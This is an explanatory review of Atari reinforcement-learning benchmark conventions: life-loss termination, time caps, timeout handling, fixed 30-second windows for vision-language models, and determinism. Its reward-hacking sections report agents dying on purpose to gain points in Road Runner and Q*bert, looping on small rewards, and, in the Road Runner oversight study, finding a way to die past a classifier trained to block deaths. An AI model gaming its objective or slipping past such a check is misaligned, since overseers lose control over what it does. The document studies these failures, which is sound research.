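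Roderick and colleagues favour the convention overall, but they caution that real-world robotics and more open-ended games may not offer a signal as clear as a lost life, so a method that relies on it may not transfer to those settings.

A designer who wants to discourage death can instead add an explicit penalty to the reward. Clark and colleagues reject life information for Atari, but when they trained an agent on the final level of Super Mario Galaxy, they subtracted a fixed 1 point for each lost life and added 1 for each extra life. The episode ended only when the agent ran out of lives or finished the level.

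### Starting where the last life ended

Roderick and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection. A Markov decision process has a fixed distribution of start states. Under life-loss termination, an episode starts wherever the last death left the game, so its starting state depends on how the agent has been playing. In Breakout, a good player starts the next life with few bricks left, while a poor player starts it with an almost complete wall. They conclude that the process is no longer Markovian.

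Treating a lost life as the end of an episode doesn't change the probabilities of the game's next states, given the current state and action. The Q-learning target also doesn't depend on where an episode began, so the value of an action up to the next death is still well defined.

The average return per "episode", however, no longer compares policies fairly. It is an average over start states, and two policies that produce different start states are being measured on different tasks. In Breakout, a low score on the second life may only mean that the agent did very well on the first and left few bricks to hit. Because each life counts as a separate episode, the agent also gets no credit for leaving its next life in a good position.

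Castro and colleagues also mention that life-loss termination hinders performance in some games because the agent cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. The agent still plays its later lives and learns the value of the situations in them, but the learning target for the action that ended the previous life leaves those values out. The algorithm therefore cannot compare surviving with dying and continuing from the new position.

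### What the comparisons found

Roderick and colleagues trained DQN on Breakout and Seaquest, ending training episodes either at each lost life or only at game over, and tested it after every 250,000 decision steps. In Breakout, the average score rose much faster with life-loss termination. The agent with game-over termination reached a similar level about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. In Seaquest, which has more moving objects and longer episodes, the agent with life-loss termination was clearly better throughout. Roderick and colleagues call life-loss termination essential for reproducing DQN's published performance.

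The Breakout result fits the idea that marking deaths mainly speeds up learning, but Breakout is a favourable case because staying alive there is almost the same as scoring. DQN's results also fluctuate a lot. The same group reports that an agent averaging over 400 points in Breakout may average only about 200 after another large batch of training. Confirming the difference in stability between the two curves would therefore take many repeated runs. Seaquest is better evidence for the convention because the gap lasted throughout training.

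Machado and colleagues cite work from 2016 for the opposite view. It included experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are rare and agents have to explore many rooms. After 200 million frames, an agent with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations averaged about 1,127 points without the life-loss signal and about 143 with it. The researchers explained that losing a life in this game, and in most others, is very different from starting a new episode.

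They called this evidence anecdotal. Both results come from a version of the game with random action repeats. For the version without them, the reported averages with and without the life-loss signal are both 273.70, which looks like a copying error. The large difference in the random version is still a reason to doubt that ending episodes when a life is lost is a harmless aid to learning.

Castro and colleagues compared the two rules in Dopamine, with five runs per setting. The choice of rule could change the reported scores dramatically, although less so for DQN than for its successors. Ending episodes at a lost life raised scores in some of the simpler games. In 2025 Castro repeated the comparison for DQN, again with five runs, and found that the rule could have a large effect there too. How much the rule helps or hurts therefore depends on both the algorithm and the game, and researchers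 who compare a new agent using one rule with an old agent using the other may credit the new algorithm with a difference caused by the rule.

Clark and colleagues trained their agent on three games with and without life information, using three runs for the version that received it. They concluded that results with life information cannot validly be compared with results without it.

Some conclusions hold under either rule. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* reports that when several agents take turns exploring and learn from shared data, each tends to play worse than an agent trained alone. The researchers had reason to suspect that the ending rule mattered, because their agents switch after each episode, and under game-over termination one agent may control the game for a long time while the others collect no experience. When they repeated the experiment with life-loss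 termination, which shortens the turns, the disadvantage remained in the combined results of all five runs. Both sides of that comparison used the same rule, so it avoids the problem Clark and colleagues warn about.

### Conflicting defaults

Machado and colleagues' recommendation has not become standard. Castro reports that in 2025 life-loss termination was off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium but on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. CleanRL uses the Stable-Baselines3 wrappers, so those two defaults are not independent choices.

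A researcher who moves an algorithm from Dopamine to CleanRL and keeps the defaults therefore also changes the training objective. In the three-lives game with γ = 0.99, an early death would reduce the discounted return by 99r instead of 0.004r. The game, algorithm and discount factor could all stay the same, and the results table would still report full-game scores.

Researchers also adopt Machado and colleagues' recommendations one at a time. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains groups of agents to play in different styles, uses sticky actions in both training and evaluation, as they recommend. But a lost life still ends the episode for the part of the agent that learns to predict the game reward, while the final score covers the whole game, as it did for DQN in 2015. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*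 follows their advice on episode endings but leaves sticky actions off. Readers therefore can't assume that a paper said to follow Machado and colleagues kept the episode going after a lost life in training.

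## Games in which losing a life raises the score

Agents in at least two Atari games have learned to die because it earned them more points, a possibility Roderick and colleagues doubted. In Road Runner, a well-timed death lets the agent replay an easy stretch. In Q*bert, dying also kills an enemy, which earns the agent enough points to regain the life.

### Replaying level 1 of Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player runs along a desert road, chased by Wile E. Coyote. The player starts with three lives, according to *OCAtari* (2023), a set of Atari environments that track the objects on the screen. The player scores by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote, and loses a life by being caught by the coyote, being hit by a truck or falling off a cliff.

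*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest account of the exploit. If the agent dies at a precise moment, it has to repeat part of level 1. It earns more there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. With three lives and no extra ones, an agent could do this only twice, because the third death ends the game.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. A person watched the agent for the first 4.5 hours of training and blocked any action that would lose a life on level 1. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over. An early version of the classifier kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way to die. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The classifier presumably allowed this because the position looked unlike its training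 examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the classifier, and the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Without any oversight, the rate was 0.005, or one death every 200 frames.

Their training curve also helps distinguish deaths that raise the reward from deaths that are mistakes. Before the agent found the new exploit, the death rate jumped several times and the reward dropped each time, so those deaths were ordinary failures.

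The agent used A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together, with γ = 0.99 and unclipped rewards. Saunders and colleagues list life-loss termination among the settings for their Space Invaders agent but not for Road Runner. The exploit suggests that Road Runner episodes ended only at game over, because with life-loss termination the points earned in the replay would not count towards the value of dying.

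Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, also mention a Road Runner exploit, probably the same one, that differs greatly from human play, but do not explain how it works. Their agent, DQfD, learned from recorded human games as well as its own experience. *Observe and Look Further* reports that Hester and colleagues ended training episodes only at game over.

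| Road Runner player | Score |
|---|---|
| Human, five games | 8,400 to 20,200 |
| Imitation of the human games only | 8,795 |
| DQfD | 50,200 |
| Similar agent without human games | 51,688 |

Each agent's score is an average over four runs, using the best stretch of training from each run. Learning from the human games put DQfD ahead for the first 36 million steps, but the agent trained without them then caught up. The human's score is not a demanding benchmark, because the recordings contain only 5,574 steps in total. If each step covers four frames, a game lasted about 75 seconds on average.

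### Winning the life back in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, describe an agent that collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it repeated this cycle:

1. It let an enemy come right up to it.
2. It jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed.
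3. It lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn an extra one.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained the agent with an evolution strategy. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of the network, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters and runs each copy for one episode. It then moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies. The algorithm has no Q-learning target or discount factor, and the researchers did not clip rewards.

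They also let episodes continue after a death so that the algorithm could find strategies that span several lives. An episode could last 25,000 decision steps, or nearly 28 minutes. If they had stopped each episode at the first death, an agent could not have used the extra life, and selection would have been unlikely to favour the cycle.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no separate score for sacrificing lives. Their three main Q*bert runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The first average almost certainly comes from a different discovery, a bug in the game that brought close to a million points in some episodes, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the points gained by sacrificing lives.

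### When a death pays

An invented game with two levels shows how the training settings affect such a choice. The agent is at the end of level 1 with one spare life, and can either go on to level 2 or die immediately. If it dies, it scores nothing for three seconds, or 45 decision steps. It then replays 200 steps of level 1 at 3 points per step and enters level 2 on its last life.

A player earns 1 point per step on level 2. A weak player survives there for 200 steps per life and a skilled player for 1,000. After dying there, a player with a life left waits 45 steps and continues on the same level.

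If a life on level 2 lasts L steps, the discounted returns under game-over termination are

$$\text{go on} = \frac{1-\gamma^{L}}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\gamma^{L+45}\right)$$

$$\text{die} = 3\gamma^{45}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{200}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{245}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{L}}{1-\gamma}$$

Under life-loss termination, dying is worth 0 because the fatal step brings no points, and continuing is worth only what the agent earns before its next death. The last row of the table uses game-over termination but subtracts 100 points for every lost life. All rows except the first use γ = 0.99.

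| | Weak player: go on | Weak player: die | Skilled player: go on | Skilled player: die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-game score | 400 | 800 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Game-over termination | 94.0 | 172.7 | 100.0 | 173.8 |
| Life-loss termination | 86.6 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Game over, 100-point penalty | 79.4 | 71.5 | 100.0 | 73.8 |

Dying doubles the weak player's score but lowers the skilled player's by 400 points. Game-over termination favours dying for both players, which is the wrong choice for the skilled one, and life-loss termination favours playing on for both, which is the wrong choice for the weak one.

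Under game-over termination, the skilled player wrongly favors dying because discounting makes the spare life almost worthless, as in the three-lives game. Dying is still worth more when γ is raised to 0.999, at about 1,015 against 855 for going on. At γ = 0.9999, going on is worth more, at about 1,809 against 1,520 for dying.

Reward clipping can also remove the incentive to die. If the training code counts the 3 points per step on level 1 as 1, dying is worth 62.5 to the weak player and going on is still worth 94.0. Clipping prevents the skilled player's mistake too, but it lowers the weak player's actual score by 400 points.

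Both players lose two lives before the game ends, whatever they choose now. Without discounting, an explicit penalty for losing a life subtracts the same 200 points from either choice, so it cannot change which is better. At γ = 0.99, it can change the choice only because dying now brings one penalty forward. The weak player stops choosing to die now once the penalty exceeds about 91 points, and the skilled player once it exceeds about 74. A penalty between those values would lead both players to the choice with the higher score, but the designer would have to know the payoffs in advance to find it.

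In the Q*bert cycle, a penalty for each death matters even without discounting, because each extra life allows one more death. Repeating the cycle then raises the agent's return only if it earns more points than the penalty subtracts.

Saunders and colleagues tested a large penalty as an alternative to blocking. For Road Runner, they set the penalty 15,000 above the best return their agents had achieved without oversight, so that no death on level 1 could be worthwhile. Deaths became much less common, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero.

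The researchers traced a similar problem in Pong to forgetting. They treated moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as the forbidden outcome. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted this about 12 times per 1,000 episodes. The rate fell to 3 when they switched off further learning, and to 0 when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices. An agent that avoids a mistake stops seeing the penalty for it, and continued training can then make it forget to avoid that mistake. A training objective under which losing a life is never beneficial therefore does not guarantee that the agent will never lose one.

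### Good strategy or local optimum

Researchers disagree about whether the Road Runner exploit is optimal. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) defines a score exploit as maximising the score without achieving the game's stated objective. It lists Road Runner among eight games where simple exploration finds one, and describes such behaviour as optimal in ALE's terms but uninteresting to humans. Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner exploit a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, although a very different one would score higher. They add that a human player would never get stuck in it.

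Later scores support Saunders and colleagues. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports about 447,800 points in Road Runner for its agent, MEME, after 200 million frames. It gives an earlier agent, Agent57, about 25,300 points after a billion frames and 168,700 after 90 billion. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports 999,900 points for a method that returns to promising situations and explores from there. The policies that earned around 50,000 points in 2017 were therefore far from the best possible. However, scores don't show how an agent earned its points, and the stronger agents may also have given up a life when doing so raised their scores.

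The exploit can keep a weak agent from improving. An agent that dies at the end of level 1 gets less practice on level 2, so its estimate of level 2's value stays low and dying continues to look better. Saunders and colleagues say that the ordinary game does give agents an incentive to avoid these deaths, but that their agents never became good enough to learn it. Their discount factor may also have contributed, because γ = 0.99 can make the death attractive even to an agent that has mastered level 2, as the example of the skilled player shows.

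The Q*bert case is better evidence that sacrificing a life can be good play. The agent loses one life, gains another, and ends up with more points. Discounting cannot explain the choice, because the evolution strategy ranked policies by their total score over the whole episode.

Making this trade and doing nothing else for the rest of the game is harder to defend. The human player recorded by Hester and colleagues scored between 80,700 and 99,450 in Q*bert, and *First return, then explore* lists a score of 999,975. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also observed that their evolution strategies often stalled in local optima. A strong policy may well include the trade, even if an agent that abandons the level for it scores less than it could.

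Their Seaquest agents gained nothing by dying. They dived to the bottom of the sea, fired left and right, and failed to surface when their oxygen ran low. The best run averaged about 2,850 points, while the human player's worst game scored 56,510. Life-loss termination is meant to discourage this kind of death.

*Observe and Look Further* says that treating a lost life as terminal makes agents risk-averse. This caution suits Seaquest. In Road Runner, it may also correct a fault by pushing the agent on to level 2, where it can improve. In Q*bert, it keeps the agent from learning a worthwhile trade, because the agent gets no credit for the life it wins back. The terminal signal is the same in all three games, so it discourages losing a life even when the loss would be worthwhile.

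There is little direct evidence that it makes Road Runner agents score better or worse. Bellemare and colleagues report average scores after 200 million frames in two settings:

| Agent | Random action repeats, game-over termination | No random repeats, life-loss termination |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 31,614 | 24,933 |
| A3C | 36,934 | 41,059 |
| A3C with a bonus for unfamiliar situations | 49,030 | 50,646 |

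DQN scored higher with game-over termination, while both versions of A3C scored higher with life-loss termination. The settings also differ in randomness, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the ending rule, but it shows that an agent can reach about 50,000 points even when its training objective gives no credit for what follows a death. Either such a score does not require the exploit, or some agents benefit from badly timed deaths that they were trying to avoid.

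## Time caps and fixed-length play

Besides ending episodes at a lost life or game over, researchers also end them after a fixed amount of play, whatever is happening in the game. The two common limits are 18,000 frames (5 minutes of play) and 108,000 frames (30 minutes). An agent that chooses an action every fourth frame makes at most 4,500 decisions under the shorter limit and 27,000 under the longer one.

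### Games that never end and games that freeze

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that, according to the original ALE article, a small number of games need a limit to ensure they end. In Tennis, for example, agents learn to avoid losing points by not serving, so the match never finishes.

Other games wait for the player to press a button, as Breakout does before launching the ball with fire. Toromanoff and colleagues found many games that stop after a lost life until the player presses a certain button. An agent that doesn't press it can stay stuck for a long time, filling its memory with useless steps. They think game-over termination makes this worse. If losing a life triggers a reset, a wrapper that presses fire at every reset restarts play after each death. Under game-over termination, the agent has to find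 the button itself. They don't consider this a bug, because a general agent should learn to restart a game.

They also found that emulator faults freeze two games, BattleZone consistently and Yars' Revenge less often. In a frozen game, more than 20 hours of random actions brought no reward and no game over. One such freeze can ruin a training run if nothing stops the episode.

### Most points in the time allowed

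A cap also affects games that work properly, because it changes which way of playing scores best. In a hypothetical game, a fast player earns 20 points per second but dies after 10 minutes, while a careful player earns 8 points per second and never dies.

| | 5-minute cap | 30-minute cap | 10-hour cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast player | 6,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Careful player | 2,400 | 14,400 | 288,000 |

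The careful player overtakes the fast one after 25 minutes, so a researcher who uses the 5-minute cap will report that the fast player is better, and one who uses the 30-minute cap will report the opposite.

In this example, the cap mainly changes the reported score. At 15 decisions per second, the fast player earns about 1.33 points per step and the careful player 0.53. With γ = 0.99, their discounted returns at the start of the game are about 133 and 53 under any of the three caps, because a death 10 minutes away has almost no weight. An agent trained with that discount factor should therefore play fast even if it will be scored on 30-minute games. An evolution strategy that ranks policies by undiscounted score would switch to careful play when the cap rises from 5 to 30 minutes.

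In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, agents stop dying altogether. Toromanoff and colleagues note that the agents' scores then grow roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute score is about six times a 5-minute one. Good agents also become hard to tell apart. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, three strong agents had almost identical published scores because they had all reached the time limit, and the small remaining differences were weak evidence of any difference between the algorithms.

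Mistakes about the time cap can lead papers to report impossible scores. The 2017 paper that introduced PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns a policy directly, reported 2,311,815 points in Atlantis. Toromanoff and colleagues consider this almost certainly wrong, because it seems impossible to score that much in 30 minutes. The first paper on C51 contained the same mistake, and a correction was added later.

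### The dispute over removing the cap

Toromanoff and colleagues propose removing the time cap in both training and evaluation. Their benchmark, SABER, lets an episode run for up to 100 hours but stops it after 5 minutes without a reward. They want to compare agents with human world records, many of which took several hours of play. They also doubt that a cap solves the problem it was meant to solve, since agents in Pitfall and Tennis learn to do nothing even with one.

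The SABER paper tests how the episode time limit affects the scores of Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, a combination of Rainbow and IQN introduced there. Both agents trained under SABER's rules for 200 million frames, and their scores were recorded at 5 minutes, at 30 minutes and without a limit. On the paper's scale, 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record.

| Time allowed | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: mean | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: mean |
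|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN was the better of the two agents at every time limit. The medians moved little because both agents were far below the record in most games. The means rose much more, partly because a few games never ended. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, and Toromanoff and colleagues counted each of these as 200% of the record. Averaged over 58 games, these three contribute about 10.3 percentage points to its mean of 30.89%. Without a time limit, the mean therefore depends heavily on the value researchers assign to endless games.

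The experiment changes only how long the scored games last, so it doesn't test whether agents learn different behaviour under different training caps. Most games had only one training run, but in Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN reached endless play in all five of its runs, while Rainbow failed to in all five.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* argues for a 30-minute cap because, without one, an agent in a game such as Kangaroo can get stuck in a loop forever. It also argues that agents should reach a high score quickly, so on this view the right goal is to score as many points as possible in the time allowed.

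SABER's no-reward rule would stop an agent that circles without scoring, but Toromanoff and colleagues report that their own agents found loops of small rewards in Kangaroo, Bank Heist, Elevator Action, Krull and Tutankham. In Bank Heist, the agent learned that a bonus reappears when it changes level, and it kept collecting that bonus until time ran out. Each reward restarts the 5-minute clock, so only the 100-hour limit would end such an episode. One hundred hours is 21.6 million frames, so a training run of 200 million frames would contain fewer than ten episodes of that length.

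The objection is therefore a good one for training. At least every half hour, a cap returns the agent to the start of the game, where it may try something else, although the cap doesn't teach it to leave the loop.

One could cap training games and let test games run much longer. Both sides reject this because they want training and evaluation to use the same settings for realism. But the case for identical time limits seems weak to the extent that the algorithm can treat timeouts in a way that keeps the training cap from changing the objective.

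*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* found that most advanced agents used a half-hour limit on episodes, while Machado and colleagues had used 5 minutes. The half-hour limit was still the usual one in 2025, when Castro described episodes as ending at either a maximum number of steps or an end-of-episode signal.

### When a timeout counts as a game over

If the training code marks a timeout as terminal, the algorithm assigns a future value of zero to a position that may be excellent.

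The size of this error depends on the cap and the discount factor. Suppose an agent never dies and earns r per decision step, and its screen doesn't show how much time is left. If an episode lasts T steps, a timeout follows any given step with probability 1/T, as far as the agent can tell. The value V it learns then satisfies

$$V = r + \gamma\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{r}{1-\gamma\,(1-1/T)}$$

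The correct value, with no ending, is r/(1 − γ).

| Cap | Decision steps | Learned value, γ = 0.99 | Learned value, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 100r | 1,000r |
| 30 minutes | 27,000 | 99.6r | 964r |
| 5 minutes | 4,500 | 97.8r | 818r |
| 30 seconds | 450 | 82.0r | 311r |

With a half-hour cap and γ = 0.99, the mistake lowers the value by less than half a percent. This fits Pardo and colleagues' suggestion that Atari agents cope without a clock because they hardly ever reach the time limit. Strong agents reach it more often in games such as Atlantis, where every episode can end in a timeout.

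The effect is also uneven, which the average doesn't show. If an agent plays much the same game each time, it always reaches the cap in the same late level. The algorithm then assigns most of the lost value to that level's screens, and the agent may learn to treat a good position as a bad one.

Gymnasium's step function distinguishes timeouts from real endings by returning two flags after each action. The `terminated` flag marks a real ending, and `truncated` marks a stop imposed from outside the game, such as a timeout. A Q-learning program can start a new game when either flag is set, but drop the future value only when `terminated` is set. After a timeout, it uses the estimated value of the last screen as the future value.

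The separation helps only if the training code preserves it and does not merge the flags back into a single "done" signal.

### Experiments with time limits

Pardo and colleagues tested both ways of treating a timeout, as terminal or not, on small grids and simulated robots. In one grid, an agent could reach a goal worth 50 points in one corner or a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1 point and standing still cost nothing. Episodes lasted at most three steps and started from a random cell. They trained three Q-learning agents with γ = 0.99:

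| Treatment of the timeout | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| Terminal, with no clock | Heads for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it |
| Terminal, with a clock | Heads for the nearest goal if there is time, and otherwise stands still |
| Not terminal, with no clock | Heads for the more valuable goal |

The agent with a clock learned the best policy for three-step games, and the agent that looked past the timeout learned the best policy for games without a limit. The first agent learned neither. It confused a cell seen with three steps left with the same cell seen with one step left, and averaged their values. In their formula for this average, a cell next to the large goal has a value of 49, and a cell one move further away has

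$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-1 + 0.99 \times 49) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) \approx 31.3$$

The factor of 2/3 appears because one move in three ends the episode. Repeating the calculation gives a value of about 12 for a cell four moves from the large goal. An agent can't make four moves in a three-step episode, so the large goal should add nothing to that cell's value.

A clock can also change how much risk is worth taking. In another test, a car had to pass a queue of nine slots before time ran out. Waiting in the queue had a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking had an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a crash that ended the episode. PPO agents trained with a clock learned to adapt their overtaking to the time left and the distance to the exit, while those without one could only learn a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position.

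They then compared PPO with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, with ten runs per setting. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed equally well at first, but the one without a clock later stopped improving in some tasks. As agents got better, they survived until the timeout more often and so trained on more of the contradictory targets. With γ = 1, where rewards after the timeout would count in full, the version without a clock often failed badly.

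When the one-legged robot Hopper was trained in 300-step episodes, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. The extra distance earned reward, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce it. This strategy suits a 300-step task but is useless if the robot is meant to keep hopping.

For tasks without a natural end, Pardo and colleagues kept the time limit in training but let the algorithm use the estimated value of the last state. On Hopper and a two-legged walker, they trained this version of PPO on 300-step episodes and tested it for up to a million steps. It clearly outperformed ordinary PPO, even when ordinary PPO trained on 1,000-step episodes. One Hopper agent lasted the full million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, agents trained on 50-step episodes also reached many more targets in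 1,000-step tests when the algorithm used the estimate.

These results support capping training episodes and letting test episodes run much longer. They also show that training on short episodes need not make an agent short-sighted if the algorithm handles the end of each episode correctly.

Pardo and colleagues also studied an agent that learns from a memory of past steps, as DQN does. The agent had to cross a difficult grid within 200 steps, losing 1 point per step. Earlier researchers had found that a larger memory made learning much worse. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this over 30 runs, then changed only how the agent handled timeouts. Learning became much faster, and memory size had almost no effect.

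When a timeout is marked as terminal, the algorithm doesn't count the losses that would have followed, so it overvalues the position where the timeout happened. As the agent improves, it runs out of time less often and in different places, but the old marks stay in memory and continue to distort the algorithm's estimates. A larger memory keeps them for longer.

None of these experiments used an Atari game, and most of the time limits were far shorter than half an hour. The table of learned values suggests that the same error would usually be much less harmful in ALE with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, though it could matter more at 0.999.

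### Thirty-second windows for vision-language models

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter limit. It tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, on 20 Atari games. The model receives instructions, recent screens and feedback, and answers with a short line of reasoning and one to ten actions. The game pauses while the model computes its answer.

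Every run lasts 30 seconds. If the game ends early, the program resets it immediately and play continues. Fu and colleagues assume ALE runs at 30 frames per second and repeat each action for three frames, so a run contains 300 actions and 900 frames. The original console draws 60 frames per second, so 900 frames would last only 15 seconds on it.

If an episode ends at game over, a model that loses its last life can't score any more points. In a fixed window, it can keep scoring in a new game, so it loses only its progress in the old game and any time it needs to start scoring again. Dying can even raise its total score if points are easiest to earn at the start of a game.

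Fu and colleagues chose the fixed window because a longer game gives a model more chances to score, which mixes its skill at reading the screen with its attitude to risk. They also wanted scores that vary less from run to run. They compared the two rules using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from Google:

| Game | Rule | Runs | Average score ± standard error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
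| DemonAttack | Game over | 30 | 70.0 ± 6.6 | 36.3 |
| DemonAttack | 30 seconds | 10 | 41.0 ± 4.3 | 13.7 |
| Phoenix | Game over | 30 | 171.3 ± 19.5 | 106.6 |
| Phoenix | 30 seconds | 10 | 198.0 ± 27.4 | 86.6 |

Fu and colleagues describe the standard deviation, which measures how much single runs differ, as substantially larger under the game-over rule in both games. The evidence for this is good for DemonAttack but weak for Phoenix. With only ten runs, and assuming roughly normal scores, the true standard deviation for Phoenix in the fixed window could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 158, a range that includes the figure for the game-over rule.

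They also tested whether a sentence about survival changes how models play. Under the game-over rule, they told models playing Phoenix that being hit by a bomb loses a life, that the game ends after three lost lives, and that avoiding hits was the top priority. They then classified 100 samples of each model's written reasoning by whether it focused on scoring or on survival.

| Model and prompt | Focused on scoring | Focused on survival | Neither | Average score |
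|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary prompt | 76 | 19 | 5 | 177.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, survival prompt | 68 | 25 | 7 | 195.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary prompt | 59 | 34 | 7 | 239.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, survival prompt | 80 | 16 | 4 | 243.8 |

Fu and colleagues discuss the result for Flash, which can be explained simply by the model focusing more on survival, and so living longer and scoring more. The result for Pro does not fit this explanation, because its score rose slightly even though it wrote about survival less than half as often after being told to put survival first.

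The change in Flash's reasoning could also be chance. If the 100 samples are independent, a shift from 19 to 25 would occur fairly often without any real effect, while Pro's drop from 34 to 16 would be rare. The gain of 17.5 points is small compared with the standard deviation of Flash's scores in single Phoenix games, which was about 107. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that asking a model to survive reliably makes it play for survival. Fu and colleagues also warn elsewhere that a model's written reasoning may not fully explain what it does.

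The frozen-game problem also reappears. Without text messages about rewards and lost lives, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to serve a new ball in Breakout, and its average score fell from 2.3 to 1.5. One missed button press can use up most of such a short run. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear difference, scoring 4.5 with the messages and 4.7 without them.

Fu and colleagues prompted these models and did not train them on the games, so there was no learning target for a timeout or a lost life to change. The ending rule could affect how the models played only through the prompt and the course of the game. It affected their scores by determining how long they could play.

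## Deterministic games, random starts and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, so an agent that sends the same joystick commands gets the same game every time. A memorised list of commands can therefore score as well as a policy that responds to the screen. To prevent this, researchers randomise either the start of the game or the commands that reach it. A random start doesn't change the value of each action, but randomising the commands changes what the agent maximises.

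### Same actions, same game

Machado and colleagues explain that in almost all games, the emulator Stella's behavior depends only on the agent's actions. The console's memory and the joystick input are enough to infer the emulator's next state. A reset can leave different values in the timers, registers and memory, but ALE contains code that prevents this, so each game always starts in the same state.

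Suppose a researcher records the actions a good policy takes in a deterministic game, then resets the emulator and replays them. The screens, rewards and final score will be identical. The policy is closed-loop, meaning that each action depends on what the agent sees, while the recorded list is open-loop, meaning that every action is fixed in advance. Both earn the same discounted return and the same reported score, so the researcher can't tell from either number which one played.

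The difference appears only when something changes. If the ball in Breakout arrives slightly further to the left, a policy that has learned to follow the ball can still return it, but replaying the list moves the paddle to the old place. People who played on the original console rarely met the same game twice, because nobody presses the buttons on exactly the same frames each time, as a computer program easily can.

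### How the Brute memorises a game

Two research groups showed in 2015 that programs could reach the best scores of the time by memorising action sequences and ignoring the screen. One of these programs was the Brute, which Machado and colleagues later described in full. It stores every game it plays in a tree. Each node of the tree stands for a complete history, meaning every action, screen and reward since the reset. The program works like this:

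1. It starts at the root of the tree, which stands for a freshly reset game.
2. At each node, it usually takes the action with the highest recorded value. If it has tried none of the actions there, it picks one at random.
3. Now and then it takes a random action anyway. The chance of this falls with the number of visits to the node, so the Brute seldom leaves the early part of a path that it has followed many times.
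4. When the game ends, it works backwards from the last node to the root and updates the value of each action it took.
5. In the next game, it follows the best path found so far until a random action leads it somewhere new.

The update in step 4 is

$$\hat q(h,a) = r + \max_{b}\, \hat q(h',b)$$

where h is the history before action a, r is the reward and h′ is the history afterwards. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so they never win the comparison. The formula has no discount factor because Machado and colleagues set it to 1 for the Brute, which therefore maximises the undiscounted score itself.

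Suppose the Brute scores 200 points in the first game. In the second game, it repeats the first 400 actions, then takes a random one and ends with 260 points. The backward pass raises the value of the shared part of the path to 260, and from then on the Brute follows the new branch. If the second game had ended with 150 points, the Brute would have gone back to the old branch.

In a deterministic game, an agent can learn from a single trial exactly what an action does after a given history. The recorded value is a lower bound on what the agent can achieve from there, because it has earned that much before and can do so again. Machado and colleagues add that in most Atari games, a general purpose matters more than any single action, so a path that differs slightly from a good one is often good too.

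Each node includes the screens, but the list of actions already determines them, so they add no information. The Brute also cannot apply what it learned on one screen to a similar one.

Even so, it did well in some games. After 50 million frames without added randomness, it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix and 1,432 in Space Invaders, about twice DQN's averages of 3,501 and 673. It did clearly worse than DQN in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Freeway. In the earlier 2015 work, which scored agents differently, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

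### What small disturbances do to a memorised game

The Brute is an extreme case, built to exploit determinism. In 2015, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone asked whether HyperNEAT, an ordinary learning method that evolves neural networks over many generations, had also benefited from determinism. Machado and colleagues reproduce their comparison of two versions, memorizing-NEAT, which relied on the games being deterministic, and randomized-NEAT, which trained with random disturbances.

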